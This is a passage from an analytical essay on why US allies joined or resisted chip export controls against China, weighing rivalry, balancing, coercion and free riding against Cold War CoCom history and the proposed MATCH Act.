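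A later experiment, Yeung and Xu's *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, gave people real warnings about China from either the Trump or the Biden administration. Whichever administration gave the warning, support for an assertive foreign policy rose by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Their feelings about each other also stayed about the same.

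Each party can become tougher on China without becoming more willing to help the other, which may be how the MATCH Act got sponsors from both parties. But these studies measure speech and opinions rather than sacrifices, and people can cooperate with colleagues they dislike. The studies are therefore only modest evidence against the prediction that rivalry tightens cooperation within each bloc.

### Is balancing a different explanation?

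International relations scholars use "balancing" to mean that states arm themselves or join forces against a threatening country. The within-bloc prediction, as worded in this test, covers balancing. If China looks more dangerous and the allies voluntarily restrict more sales, the prediction is correct whether their ministers acted from loyalty or calculation. Balancing is an alternative only to the psychological explanation, that people help a group because it is theirs.

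Balancing against China and loyalty to the bloc lead to different predictions about who should help most. A balancing government responds to the danger it faces itself. Japan has a territorial dispute with China, while the Netherlands, as Lind and Mastanduno note, faces no direct Chinese threat, so under balancing Japan should do more. Loyalty to the bloc would give the Dutch a reason to help anyway. In 2023 Japan did restrict more kinds of chipmaking tool than the Netherlands, but that is weak evidence that it gave up more.

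South Korea and Taiwan are even closer to China, but they also fear Chinese retaliation and being drawn into a war. A nearby threat gives a country more reason both to weaken its neighbor and to avoid provoking it, so we can't use distance from China to determine which motive it acted on.

Olson and Zeckhauser make an exception to their theory for all-out war and periods of exceptional insecurity, when governments want all the defense they can get and don't cut back because an ally is doing more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American forces grew. The Dutch government feels much less threatened by China than that, so even with a real increase in concern, it might still leave some of the work to others.

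### What happened to CoCom

CoCom, the Cold War export control group, lasted from 1949 to 1994, long enough to see how its members acted as the Soviet threat rose and fell. *Economic Containment* (Mastanduno, 1992) studies how they managed to cooperate. They met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of controlled goods, and their decisions applied to every member at the same time. The recent chip controls have no such arrangement, so Chinese factories could stockpile machines while each ally prepared its own rules.

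The United States had enormous leverage in the early years, because Western Europe depended on American aid. But Mastanduno's *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988) argues that officials were reluctant to use it. The Battle Act threatened to cut off aid but let the president make exceptions, and presidents made them. The State Department thought Washington shouldn't coerce its allies, and its view prevailed. The allies still knew that the threat existed, much as the Dutch knew that Washington could put pressure on them. But aid fell sharply after 1955 and CoCom survived for almost four more decades, so aid alone can't explain why its members stayed.

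The Korean War made West European governments more willing to restrict trade. After it ended in 1953, Britain pressed for shorter lists of controlled goods, and CoCom agreed to them in 1954.

| List | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|
| I: banned | 270 | 167 |
| II: limited by quantity | 80 | 23 |
| III: watched | 124 | 62 |
| Total | 474 | 252 |

This roughly fits the within-bloc prediction, since controls grew under threat and shrank when it eased. But Washington's allies also agreed to enforce the shorter lists better in return. And the countries most exposed to the Soviet Union weren't the keenest on restricting its trade. Norway, Denmark and Belgium were especially wary of the risks.

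In the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved, members, including the United States, asked for thousands of exceptions a year. Lind and Mastanduno report that as the Americans asked for more, other members did too. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved their missile guidance. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, at first refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar ones. The machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Like the players in the public goods games, companies and governments were less willing to hold back when others didn't.

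The worst quarrel came when rivalry was rising. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline and extended its sanctions to products that used American technology. European governments told their companies to carry out the contracts anyway. Margaret Thatcher, though a firm opponent of the Soviet Union, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The United States had made the quarrel worse by resuming grain sales to the Soviet Union earlier in 1981. Martin notes that American companies lobbied against the sanctions and members of Congress introduced bills to end them, which made the threat less believable. Washington lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

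The difference between Korea and the pipeline suggests that an increase in rivalry may tighten cooperation within a bloc only when most of its members feel it. In 1950, fear rose among both the Americans and their allies. In the early 1980s, American fear rose much faster than European fear, and Washington demanded sacrifices that its allies thought pointless.

CoCom disbanded in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the much looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it. This fits both balancing and group loyalty but doesn't rule out coercion, since Washington also had less reason to press its allies once the Soviet threat was gone.

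Lind and Mastanduno argue that cooperation should be harder now because trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than 10% of CoCom members' total, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But cooperation can survive quarrels. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* notes that Cold War officials constantly complained that CoCom wasn't working, and argues that it did work.

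### Five facts and six explanations

No known study from 2025 or 2026 tests these explanations against each other with data on allied chip controls. Lind and Mastanduno come closest by comparing those controls with CoCom. They conclude that control of key supplies works best in the short term, before the target adapts and allies tire of the costs. Mastanduno also wrote the two CoCom histories, so the three works aren't independent.

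The table compares six explanations with the main facts. "Rivalry" here means the kind of group loyalty seen in the experiments, together with the prediction about cooperation between the blocs.

| Explanation | Allied alignment in 2023 | Gaps in it | Revolt of 2026 | China's pooling | Revived US–China talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Fits | Against | Partly fits | Partly fits | Fits |
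| Balancing | Fits | Partly fits | Partly fits | Partly fits | No prediction |
| Coercion | Partly fits | Partly fits | Too early to tell | Partly fits | No prediction |
| Free riding | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits | No prediction |
| A leader that pays first | Fits | Against | Fits | No prediction | No prediction |
| Domestic politics and company interests | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

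The 2023 alignment and its gaps are the best evidence for telling the explanations apart. Free riding and company interests don't easily explain the alignment, because the Dutch and Japanese governments gave up some of their own companies' sales. The gaps are hard to explain by loyalty to the bloc, which should have narrowed them as rivalry grew. The servicing that continued also doesn't fit well with the idea that allies follow a leader that accepts losses first. Coercion can explain the gaps only if Washington held back from using its power, which is roughly what the former official described.

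The 2026 revolt is weaker evidence than its prominence suggests, because several explanations would have predicted resistance. It came after a trade truce with China and after Washington had made exceptions for Nvidia, and the bill at issue would cost ASML a great deal of money.

China's pooling also fits most of these explanations at least partly. Beijing may be responding to an American threat or to the loss of foreign supplies, but several of its plans are older than the AI rivalry. Free riding explains why Chinese companies often wait for orders before they pool anything. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that members of very large groups rarely pay for shared benefits voluntarily, which is why states collect taxes. Local governments that want their own data centers, and companies that want one another's customers, would produce the same pattern.

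Either reduced rivalry or domestic politics could explain why the US and China resumed talks. Relations had improved, but both presidents also wanted successful summits. The other theories concern how countries cooperate against a rival and are little help in predicting when they will talk to it.

The outcome of the MATCH Act should be more informative. If it becomes law and the Dutch comply while still objecting, that would be good evidence of coercion but not much evidence about loyalty. If they tell ASML to ignore the law, as European governments told their companies to ignore the pipeline sanctions, American control of key supplies is less powerful than it looks. If the bill fails and the Dutch, under no other threat, end servicing at advanced Chinese factories anyway, that would be hard to explain by coercion or ASML's interests.
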